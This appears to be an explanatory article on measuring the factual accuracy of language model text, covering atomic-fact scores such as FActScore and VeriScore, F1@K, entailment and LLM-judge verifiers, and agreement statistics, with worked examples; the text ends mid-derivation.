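# Measuring the factual accuracy of language model text: atomic facts, faithfulness scores and expert ground truth

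## What does it mean to measure whether a model's text is accurate?

Factuality evaluation measures how accurate the statements in a text are. Much current work applies it to large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on very large collections of writing and can answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Their prose is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong. Researchers usually call a false or unsupported statement from an LLM a hallucination, although they do not all define the word the same way.

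One verdict per answer is enough for a short question, such as what the capital of France is. Longer answers mix true and false statements, often within a single sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such a mixture in 40% of the sentences that the ChatGPT of that time wrote in short biographies. The single verdict "inaccurate" would cover both a biography with one wrong date and a biography invented from start to finish. A lenient grader might instead pass an answer that contains errors. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a study of systems that answer from sources containing planted falsehoods, warns that whole-answer scores reward a general match with the topic and can hide a wrong year or place.

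A percentage gives more detail than a verdict of accurate or inaccurate, but its meaning depends on how the researchers produced it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models in four ways. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on factual questions it had to answer from memory, 39.2% on questions about images, 62.1% on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document, and 73.2% on questions for which it could search the web. The spread is partly due to differences in the tasks' difficulty. Still, none of the four figures is the model's accuracy in general, and their average, 51.3%, does not measure its performance on any actual task.

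### Unit, reference and rule

Every accuracy score depends on three choices: which unit of text to judge, which reference to compare it with, and which rule to use to combine the verdicts.

The sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes in physics" is wrong because Curie's second prize was in chemistry. If a checker grades whole sentences, the entire sentence counts as wrong. If it grades whole responses, this one error may cause several paragraphs of correct text to be marked wrong too. A checker can instead split the text into claims, which are statements it can check separately, until each claim carries one piece of information. Researchers call these smallest claims atomic facts and call this process decomposition. The sentence about Curie contains four atomic facts, and only the last is wrong: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two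 Nobel Prizes, and she won both in physics.

Some researchers instead mark spans, the exact stretches of text that contain an error. Even then, the score depends a good deal on the unit of annotation. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, scored the same prediction against annotations of characters, words, named entities and sentences, each with its usual metric, and got scores from 0.27 to 1.00. They conclude that headline scores for responses, spans and claims are not directly comparable, even when all are labeled "hallucination detection".

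The reference can be a document supplied with the question, an encyclopedia such as Wikipedia, web search results, a gold answer (one that people have prepared and the scorer treats as correct), or an expert's judgement. One benchmark suite may use several of these. For the memory questions, Cheng and colleagues used gold answers that annotators had confirmed on Wikipedia. For the image questions, people listed facts for each image and marked those that a satisfactory answer must include. The long answers were checked only against the supplied document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) suggests that some disagreements between benchmarks arise because their makers differ in how explicitly they state what an answer is to be judged against.

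Checkers commonly combine verdicts in one of two ways. They can report the share of claims that the reference supports, called factual precision, or apply a stricter rule that fails the whole response if any claim lacks support. Min and colleagues give an example of two texts with factual precision of 66.7% and 10%, both of which score zero under the strict rule. The strict rule also penalizes longer responses. If each claim independently had a 98% chance of being supported, a response with five claims would pass about 90% of the time and one with fifty claims about 36% of the time, even though their individual claims are equally reliable. Cheng and colleagues apply the strict rule to their document task. That rule suits a reader who needs to trust every line. Factual precision has a different weakness, since it counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong middle name.

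Smaller decisions within the rule can change a score just as much. *Trust Before Fusion* awards half a point for a partly supported claim, where a stricter scheme would award nothing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that one method's precision was 0.101 when responses containing no claims were counted as zero and 0.781 when they were excluded.

### Supported, contradicted and absent

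A reference can support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. Suppose the reference consists only of the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867." The claim that Curie was born in Warsaw is *supported* because the sentence gives sufficient evidence for it. The claim that she was born in Paris is *contradicted*. The claim that she had a sister named Bronisława is *absent* because the sentence neither supports nor contradicts it. That claim is true, but if the model had invented a sister named Ingrid, that claim would be absent too, so absence doesn't indicate whether a claim is true.

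The names of these verdicts vary. Belikova and Rykov write "undetermined" instead of "absent". The annotators in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) chose between Supported, Refuted, NotEnoughInfo and Unevaluable, the last for opinions and other statements that are neither true nor false. Many scores reduce the three verdicts to two. In its main experiment, *ElementCheck* (2026) merges refuted claims and claims without enough information into one class, "not supported", which puts Bronisława and Ingrid in the same class as the birth in Paris. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* makes the same point about scores based on retrieved evidence, which give a true claim the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it.

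### Faithfulness and factual correctness

Whether a claim that is absent from the source should count as an error depends on whether the researcher wants to measure faithfulness or factual correctness. A text is *faithful* to a source if the source supports everything the text says, and *factually correct* if everything it says is true. If a hospital letter contains a wrong date, a summary that copies the date is faithful but factually incorrect. Silently correcting the date would make the summary factually correct but unfaithful.

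Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two criteria into formulas for short questions with reference answers. Let *a* be the model's answer, *R* the set of reference answers and *c* a claim in the answer. The sign ⊨ means "gives sufficient evidence for", and ¬*c* means that *c* is false. Each formula yields 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The one for faithfulness is

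$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c\in \text{claims}(a): R\not\models c\right]$$

In words: label the answer a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. The one for factual correctness is

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, c\in \text{claims}(a): R\models\neg c\ \lor\ \big(\text{verifiable}(c)\land\neg\,\text{true}(c)\big)\right]$$

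This formula labels an answer a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or at least one specific, checkable claim (a name, a date, a number) that is untrue. Under both formulas, one bad claim is enough for an answer to fail, but they differ in what makes a claim bad.

The difference shows in the question "What is the capital of France?" with the reference answer "Paris".

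| Model's answer | What it contains | Faithfulness label | Factual-correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | The correct answer alone | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | The correct answer and a false detail | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon." | A wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine." | The correct answer and a true detail absent from the reference | 1 | 0 |

The two criteria disagree only about the river. Chatbots often elaborate, and reference answers are often only a word or two long, so this case is common, and Valjakka and colleagues found that it distorted many automatic labels. They do not argue that faithfulness is the wrong criterion everywhere. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract does not want it to include anything that is missing from the contract, even if it is true.

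The formula for factual correctness also only approximates truth. It counts a claim as true if the annotators judged it true, and they began with the reference answer and turned to Wikipedia or a web search when it did not settle the matter. A claim that contradicts the reference counts as a hallucination even if the reference is mistaken. Vague false claims are not penalized, because only specific claims need to be true. The answer "I am not sure" gets a 0, even though it is unhelpful rather than false.

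### Entailment models and LLM judges

People can give these verdicts, but checking a long answer by hand is slow, so most measures use a program, here called a verifier. One kind of verifier relies on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "Curie was born in Warsaw", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't give the year.

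Natural language inference (NLI) models are language models trained to detect whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) shows the usual procedure. The source is entered as the premise and the model's answer as the hypothesis, and the NLI model returns a probability that the source entails the answer. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives a hallucination score, and the answer is flagged if the score passes a threshold set on separate examples. A low probability of entailment can mean that the source contradicts the answer or does not address it. Such a detector therefore tests whether the answer is faithful to the source.

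An LLM judge is a language model that researchers prompt to grade another model's output. The prompt can contain a supplied document, a gold answer or a list of required facts, together with an instruction on what counts as an error. Judges can apply different criteria, depending largely on that instruction. Because models tend to favour their own outputs, Cheng and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges from different companies on their document task. A consistent judge can also be a poor one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always preferred whichever answer came first would be perfectly consistent from one run to the next.

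### False alarms, missed errors and agreement

A verifier can mark accurate text as an error, which is a *false alarm*, or pass an error as accurate, which is a *missed error*. The balance between the two depends partly on the threshold, because a stricter one catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. On short question answering, Faujdar and Kadvani's NLI detector missed 37.5% of the hallucinated answers, and their figures imply that it flagged roughly one in ten of the accurate ones.

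Papers report these mistakes as "false positives" and "false negatives", but they differ on which class is positive. Valjakka and colleagues, and Faujdar and Kadvani, treat hallucinated as the positive class, so their false positives are false alarms. Cheng and colleagues treat accurate as the positive class, so their false positives are missed errors. Readers therefore can't compare false positive rates across these papers by name alone. *EAVer* (2026) calls its missed-error rate the False Support Rate, a plainer term for the share of unsupported claims that a verifier labels as supported.

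The choice of positive class also affects F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-5, one of the two models they chose as judges, with human ratings of 320 responses. Its F1 was 80 with accurate responses as the positive class and 50 with inaccurate ones. Reporting only the higher figure would make GPT-5 look much better at catching errors than it is.

To find out whether a verifier is any good, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels, and they check the human labels by having a second person repeat some of the work. Raw agreement flatters both comparisons, because two graders will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

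$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two people each check 100 claims, and each calls 90 supported and 10 unsupported. They agree on 84 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, so $p_o$ is 0.88. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on "supported" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and on "unsupported" with probability 0.1 × 0.1, which makes $p_e$ 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Despite the 88% agreement, each person rejected only four of the ten claims that the other rejected. If each person had called half the claims supported, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and the same 88% would give a kappa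 of 0.76. Two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues were close to this second case, agreeing on 271 of 300 answers, or 90.3%, with a kappa of 0.808.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower the measured agreement between LLM judges and people. Norman and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges with human choices between pairs of answers in MT-Bench, a widely used test of overall answer quality, not only accuracy. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance may not explain the whole gap, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the average gap was about 10 points.

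## How does an atomic-fact score work, and how closely does it match human checking?

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of atomic facts in a model's text that a chosen knowledge source supports. Most later scores that split text into claims build on it. Min and colleagues first had people split and check the text, then built a program to do the same work and tested how well it computed the score.

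### The definition and its assumptions

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the model, $\mathcal{X}$ a set of prompts and $\mathcal{C}$ the knowledge source. For a response $y$, let $\mathcal{A}_y$ be the list of atomic facts in it. The score of that one response is its factual precision:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbf{1}\left[a\text{ is supported by }\mathcal{C}\right]$$

The model's score is the average of these values over the prompts it answered:

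$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M})=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\left[f(\mathcal{M}_x)\mid\mathcal{M}_x\text{ responds}\right]$$

Each response counts equally, however long it is. If the source supports 9 of 10 facts in one biography and 25 of 50 in another, the score is the average of 90% and 50%, or 70%. Pooling the facts would give 34 of 60, or 57%. The score also excludes abstentions, so a model that wrote one biography with every fact supported and declined every other request would score 100%. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. Later measures such as F1@K add a form of recall.

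The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't conflict with itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come close to meeting these assumptions, though each one sometimes fails even there.

Whether a source supports a fact is sometimes debatable, and Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements between two annotators to such cases. For example, Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title and credits him with an early patent on the metal detector, but also says that Alexander Graham Bell had invented one some forty years earlier. Annotators could reasonably differ over whether the article supports the claim that Fischer is an inventor. Agreement is even harder to reach on scientific text. *Does Finetuning with Scientific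 Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators struggled to agree even on which claims were worth checking.

Equal weighting causes larger problems. In a response with 40 facts, falsifying the one fact the user asked about lowers the score by only 2.5 points. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tests this weakness with 6,733 queries and responses minimally altered to omit or falsify key information. Existing metrics were only weakly sensitive to these changes. Most of what a model writes is also peripheral. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, annotators judged that only a quarter of 1,913 claims from model answers directly addressed the question. When asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, one model wrongly answered that there is normally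 a fee, then correctly gave the number to call. Equal weighting counts both claims the same, although only the first answers the question.

Splitting text into facts implicitly gives some errors more weight than others. In one worked example that Min and colleagues gave their splitting model, a single clause about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes five overlapping facts, from "Collins became an astronaut" to a version that adds the third group, NASA and 1963. Getting his profession wrong would make all five facts false, but getting the year wrong would affect only one.

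Wikipedia also sometimes contradicts itself. Its article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table. A correct page can also go out of date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* attached a date to each verdict because 46% of its questions had answers that could change. FActScore's formula has no date, so a score is only well defined for a fixed copy of the source.

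### What the human annotators found

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They sampled evenly across five levels of prominence and four world regions, so the average scores reflect that mix and not the people users ask about most often. The researchers asked three systems for a biography of each person: InstructGPT and the ChatGPT of that time, both from OpenAI, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with web search.

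InstructGPT drafted the lists of atomic facts, and annotators corrected them, splitting facts in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A separate group of freelance fact-checkers searched English Wikipedia and gave each fact one of three labels. *Supported* meant that Wikipedia backed the fact. *Not-supported* meant that Wikipedia contradicted the fact or didn't mention it. *Irrelevant* meant that the fact didn't belong in the biography, because it concerned something else or depended on an earlier mistake. For example, if a biography wrongly says that a singer appeared in a television show, the fact that it is a television show is true but irrelevant.

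The human labeling cost about $4 per biography. Two people labeled the same 10% of the data and agreed on 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Correcting for chance agreement, estimated from the overall frequency of each label, gives kappas of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73, so PerplexityAI, which had the highest factual score, was also the hardest to check consistently.

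| System | Facts per biography | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | Abstained | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI | 40.8 | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% |

The score is the supported share divided by the share of prompts answered. For ChatGPT this is 50.0 / 85.8, or 58.3%. Irrelevant facts therefore stay in the denominator and lower the score as much as false ones do. PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person, lost more points to irrelevance than to lack of support. Without irrelevant facts, the three scores would be about 49%, 65% and 85%.

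These scores are now out of date. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write biographies of the same 183 people. About 94.5% of its facts were supported in biographies of around 100 words, and 90.5% in biographies of around 500. The researchers searched Google when Wikipedia did not support a fact, so their scoring was somewhat more lenient than the original.

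In the 2023 data, scores fell steeply for biographies of less prominent people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could search the web. Scores were also lower for facts later in a biography. Min and colleagues suggested that this happens because models begin with well-documented facts such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones.

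Zhao and colleagues tested these explanations on GPT-4o. They falsified the opening sentence of each biography, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. Of the facts in the later sentences, 91.2% were supported, against 90.8% after a true opening, so the early error did not reduce later accuracy. Asking for more text on a single topic did reduce accuracy. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on either a person's early life or their career, 86.0% of the facts were supported, compared with 88.3% when it divided the 400 words between the two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model gradually runs out of facts it has learned well. The difference is modest, but it was similar for all three pairs of topics they tried.

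Min and colleagues also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts to see why a system with web access had made them:

- A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13. One biography, for example, made the baseball player Eric Hacker the league's Pitcher of the Year, where Wikipedia has Pitcher of the Week.
- Seven emerged only from reading a whole page, often because something that Wikipedia should have mentioned was missing. The 1934 film *Cleopatra* does not appear on the actress Julia Faye's page, nor does she appear on the film's.
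- Five were subjective statements, often opinions that PerplexityAI had copied from Wikipedia without attributing them.
- Three were the annotators' own mistakes, one was irrelevant to the person, and one came from an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

A "Not-supported" label covers clear falsehoods, reasonable inferences from what the source doesn't mention, and some labeling errors. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation was little help in telling the two apart.

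### How the automatic version works

Checking the 6,500 biographies that Min and colleagues later scored would have cost $26,000 by hand, at $4 each. Their program, which they call an estimator, does the annotators' work in four steps.

1. It cuts the response into sentences, and InstructGPT breaks each sentence into atomic facts by following worked examples.
2. For each fact, a retrieval model selects the five best-matching passages from the person's Wikipedia page.
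3. The program gives a language model these passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?". It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two words or, if it cannot see the probabilities, looks for either word in the reply.
4. An optional nonparametric check hides the words of the fact one at a time. A second model estimates how likely each hidden word is by looking for matching text in the source. The fact passes if the average probability is above a threshold.

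The ensemble version counts a fact as supported only if it passes both the language model's check and the nonparametric check. The nonparametric check helps when the language model relies on a stereotype. For example, the language model answered "True" to the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even with retrieved passages, apparently because of his name. The nonparametric check rejected the claim using a passage that describes him as Canadian. Adding this check can only turn supported verdicts into unsupported ones, so it never raises the score. This corrects a verifier that accepts too many facts, but makes a verifier too strict if its errors in each direction already balanced out.

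Min and colleagues compared the estimated scores with the human ones. Their "error rate" is the gap between the two scores, in percentage points, not the share of wrong verdicts. The table shows the estimated scores, with this gap in brackets. Inst-LLaMA is a small open model trained to follow instructions.

| Verifier | InstructGPT (human score 42.5) | ChatGPT (58.3) | PerplexityAI (71.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
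| Inst-LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
| Inst-LLaMA ensemble | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |
| ChatGPT ensemble | 37.3 (−5.2) | 53.6 (−4.7) | 62.8 (−8.7) |
| Random verdicts | 50.0 (+7.5) | 50.0 (−8.3) | 50.0 (−21.5) |

The paper's abstract gives the estimator's error rate as less than 2%. This holds when the best verifier is chosen for each system, with gaps of 1.4, 0.4 and 0.1 points from the human scores, but no single verifier stays under 2 points for all three systems. The Inst-LLaMA ensemble is off by 0.4 points on ChatGPT and 9.9 on PerplexityAI. It ranks the three systems correctly but shrinks PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT from 13.2 points to 2.9. Someone scoring a new model without human labels would not know which verifier to choose. Min and colleagues advise running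 both of their best variants and reporting how well the results correlate.

The gap was also larger in a small trial outside biographies. The estimator scored ChatGPT's summaries of ten research papers at 73.6%, compared with a human score of 66.2%.

### Why a correct total can hide wrong verdicts

Random verdicts came closer to the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT than Inst-LLaMA with retrieval did. This is possible because the score depends only on how many facts are marked as supported, so wrongly rejecting one fact and wrongly accepting another cancel out.

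Suppose a response contains 100 facts, of which human checkers find 60 supported and 40 unsupported. A verifier wrongly rejects 12 of the supported facts and wrongly accepts 12 of the unsupported ones. Its score is 60 − 12 + 12, or 60%, which matches the human score even though 24 of its verdicts are wrong. A reader who used those verdicts to correct the text would delete 12 supported facts and leave 12 unsupported ones.

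The cancellation also depends on the text. This verifier has a false alarm rate of 20% (12 of 60) and a missed-error rate of 30% (12 of 40). With the same rates, it would misjudge both weaker and stronger texts:

| Facts supported, out of 100 | False alarms | Missed errors | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| 60 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 90 | 18 | 3 | 75 |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the general rule for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. Let $\theta$ be the true score, $a$ the false alarm rate and $m$ the missed-error rate. The expected score is

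$$p=\theta(1-a)+(1-\theta)m$$

This equals $\theta$ only when $\theta=m/(a+m)$, which is 0.6 in the example. The verifier overestimates $\theta$ below that point and underestimates it above. Lee and colleagues work through a case with $a=0.1$ and $m=0.3$, where the point is 0.75. A verifier that looked accurate on the models of 2023 could therefore underestimate the accuracy of much better models, even if the verifier itself had not changed.

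The FActScore data contain cases of this. Min and colleagues used F1 to measure how well each verifier identified individual unsupported facts. As a verifier, ChatGPT with retrieval scored 87.5, 80.2 and 65.8 on the three systems, ahead of the Inst-LLaMA ensemble's 83.2, 70.5 and 53.3. Its total scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were nevertheless less accurate than the ensemble's, because most of its mistakes were unsupported facts it missed, and each of these raises the total. The most accurate total in the table, Inst-LLaMA's 71.6 for PerplexityAI, came from a verifier with an F1 of only 51.1, which means that at least 49% of the facts it flagged were actually supported or that it missed at least 49% of the unsupported facts.

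In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts from ChatGPT with retrieval, 70% arose because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way, so better reading would not have fixed them. Checking that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, can require the whole page. In another 17%, one passage settled the matter, but others led the model to the wrong verdict.

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true score:

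$$\theta=\frac{p-m}{1-a-m}$$

For the last row of the example, (0.75 − 0.30) / 0.50 gives 0.90. Estimating the rates requires human labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that when their example judge gives a raw score of 30%, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labeled cases, even with unlimited automatic verdicts.

A judge's error rates can differ between models, so rates estimated on one model may not be valid for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses $1-a-m$ to measure how well a judge separates right from wrong answers, with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large reached 0.38 on answers from one model and only 0.09 on answers from another. A shared correction for that subject produced a confident comparison in the wrong direction. These were exam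 questions, not atomic facts, but Min and colleagues' table suggests the same problem. Inst-LLaMA with retrieval ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, the reverse of the human ranking. A better-than-chance verifier with the same error rates on both models would have preserved the human ranking, so Inst-LLaMA was probably judging ChatGPT's facts more leniently.

### What later validations have found

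*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with open models and tested it against the original human labels. Gemma, the best of its four verifiers, gave the three systems scores of 48.8, 60.0 and 67.3, where annotators had given them 42.5, 58.3 and 71.5. It scored the weakest system too high and the strongest too low, as the formula predicts. Qwen was within 0.3 points of the human score for InstructGPT but 18.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. Olmo was at least 10 points too high for all three.

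They also scored ten models' biographies with their final setup, and the results correlated with those of both original estimators at over 0.99. The scores therefore rise and fall together, but their levels can still differ. GPT-4 scored 73.1 and 59.9 under the original estimators and 50.1 under the new one. Such scores are useful for ranking models that are far apart, provided that the same estimator scores them all. They do not establish what share of a model's facts are right, and they can fail to separate close competitors. One of the original estimators ranks GPT-4 first, while the other ranks ChatGPT first.

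Scores for single texts are less reliable than averages over many, because errors in different texts can also cancel. *FactReasoner* (2025) reports a mean absolute error of 0.14 for a FActScore-style checker rerun with the larger Llama 3.1 70B on labeled biographies. With an error of that size, a biography scored at 75% could easily have a true score of 61% or 89%.

Newer verifiers agree with people more often, but their errors still bias scores in different directions. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three recent models with two annotators. Agreement was 90% to 95% with one annotator and 80% to 90% with the other. On the second annotator's 102 claims, agreement was 82% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2 raised 12 false alarms, which leaves 6 missed errors, while Grok raised 6 false alarms and missed 14 errors. On those claims, GPT-5.2's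 score would be about 6 points too low and Grok's about 8 points too high, a gap of 14 points despite similar agreement rates.

Some verifiers are far more lenient than experts. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, experts found that almost half of the claims could not be verified from the supplied excerpts. Some open-weight models rejected only about 20%, although Gemini 3.6 Flash came close to the experts' share. Context can also make a verifier more lenient. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, the share of claims that one open model labeled supported rose from 54% to 93% when it was shown the full answer around each claim. The two commercial models tested changed much less. FActScore avoids this bias by presenting each fact without the response it came from, but some facts make no sense alone.

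The two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, chose the right verdict for only 74% and 75% of claims, even with the page the annotators had relied on. Their accuracy fell to 71% and 67% on claims that directly answered the question. The task was harder than FActScore's, with separate verdicts for claims the page contradicted and claims it didn't mention.

Differences between checkers can be larger than the effects researchers want to measure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compared five published methods of training a model to be more factual and found that changing the LLM judge or the source of evidence changed the results more than any of the methods did.

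FActScore is strict partly because it checks facts against a single Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators check 786 facts with full access to the internet, and FActScore's verdicts matched theirs only 70% of the time. Its reliance on one page was the main reason for the disagreement. For example, in a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because Flaherty's page does not mention it. FActScore matched human scores closely in the original study partly because the human annotators also used Wikipedia.

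In a pilot study on scientific text, Abu Ahmad and colleagues found that automatic fact-checking tools agreed only modestly with expert judgments. They scored models with OpenFActScore, which checked claims against the full text of survey papers, and with VeriScore, a later method that checks claims against web search results. Across 15,000 model-written paragraphs, the two scores correlated at only 0.22, so a paragraph that did well on one often did poorly on the other. Abu Ahmad and colleagues think the most likely reason for the low correlation is that the two methods used different sources.

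## Which claims should count, and how should omissions be penalised?

OpenFActScore and VeriScore, the two scores that agreed so poorly on scientific text, differ in which claims they check as well as in their sources. OpenFActScore, like FActScore, checks every statement it can extract. VeriScore checks only statements that evidence could in principle confirm or refute, and it lowers the score of a response with too few supported statements. VeriScore's two changes address weaknesses in FActScore, but they introduce new choices that can alter which model ranks higher.

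### Extracting only verifiable claims

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) was an earlier attempt to score text other than biographies. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes SAFE's steps. A language model extracts claims using FActScore's prompt, with only a short task description added. The model then rewrites each claim to resolve vague references and decides whether it is relevant enough to check. SAFE searches Google for evidence on the remaining claims, and a language model judges whether the results support them.

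Song and colleagues object that FActScore and SAFE both treat every claim as checkable, although long answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. One answer in their paper likens the pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. No source will confirm the comparison, so it can count against the model. FActScore's extractor also leaves pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game." SAFE's rewriting step resolves them, but Song and colleagues found it slow and expensive. They also found that SAFE's relevance check sometimes threw out verifiable claims.

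VeriScore is designed to avoid these problems during extraction. Song and colleagues define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" therefore remains one claim, although it contains several pieces of information. Splitting also removes the main point of some statements, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

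VeriScore's extraction model processes a response one sentence at a time. Its input includes the current sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the user's question if there is one. The model extracts claims only from the current sentence and uses the neighboring sentences to replace pronouns with names, so VeriScore needs no separate rewriting step. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and counts it as supported only if the results back every part of it.

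To test the extraction step, Song and colleagues gave three raters 120 texts from eight datasets, each with one list of claims from VeriScore and one from SAFE. The raters chose the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements. They complained about trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", and overlapping ones. For example, SAFE had turned one sentence about Longwood House into four claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

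However, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, so the study compares VeriScore with only part of SAFE. The missing check might have removed some of these claims. The raters also judged the lists by the quality VeriScore was designed for, so their preference doesn't show that its final scores are closer to the texts' real accuracy.

Some claims are verifiable in principle but can't be settled with a web search. When annotators checked 320 of VeriScore's claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the era together. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most claims with that label are ones for which it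 found too little evidence.

### F1@K and the choice of K

A response can reach perfect factual precision by stating one safe fact. Measuring true recall would require a list of everything a good answer should contain, which nobody has for most open questions. SAFE replaces the list with a number, *K*, the count of supported claims at which recall reaches its maximum. VeriScore uses the same device. If a response contains *T* claims and the source supports *S* of them, then

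$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with $F_1@K$ set to 0 when *S* is 0. A model's score is the average over its responses.

The choice of *K* can decide which of two answers scores higher. Suppose a short answer has 12 claims, 11 of them supported, and a long one has 40, with 28 supported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall, K = 11 | F1@11 | Recall, K = 32 | F1@32 |
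|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 11 of 12 supported | 0.92 | 1.00 | **0.96** | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Long: 28 of 40 supported | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.88 | **0.78** |

The short answer ranks first for every *K* up to 14, and the long one ranks first from 15 upward. Both values of *K* in the table come from Song and colleagues, who set *K* for each kind of prompt to the median number of claims across all the models' responses. The median was 11 for everyday chatbot conversations and 32 for LongFact, a set of questions written to draw out long answers. Because the median depends on which models are compared, adding several verbose models could lower a concise model's score even if its answers stayed the same.

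A little algebra shows how strongly the measure can favor length. As long as *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+K}$$

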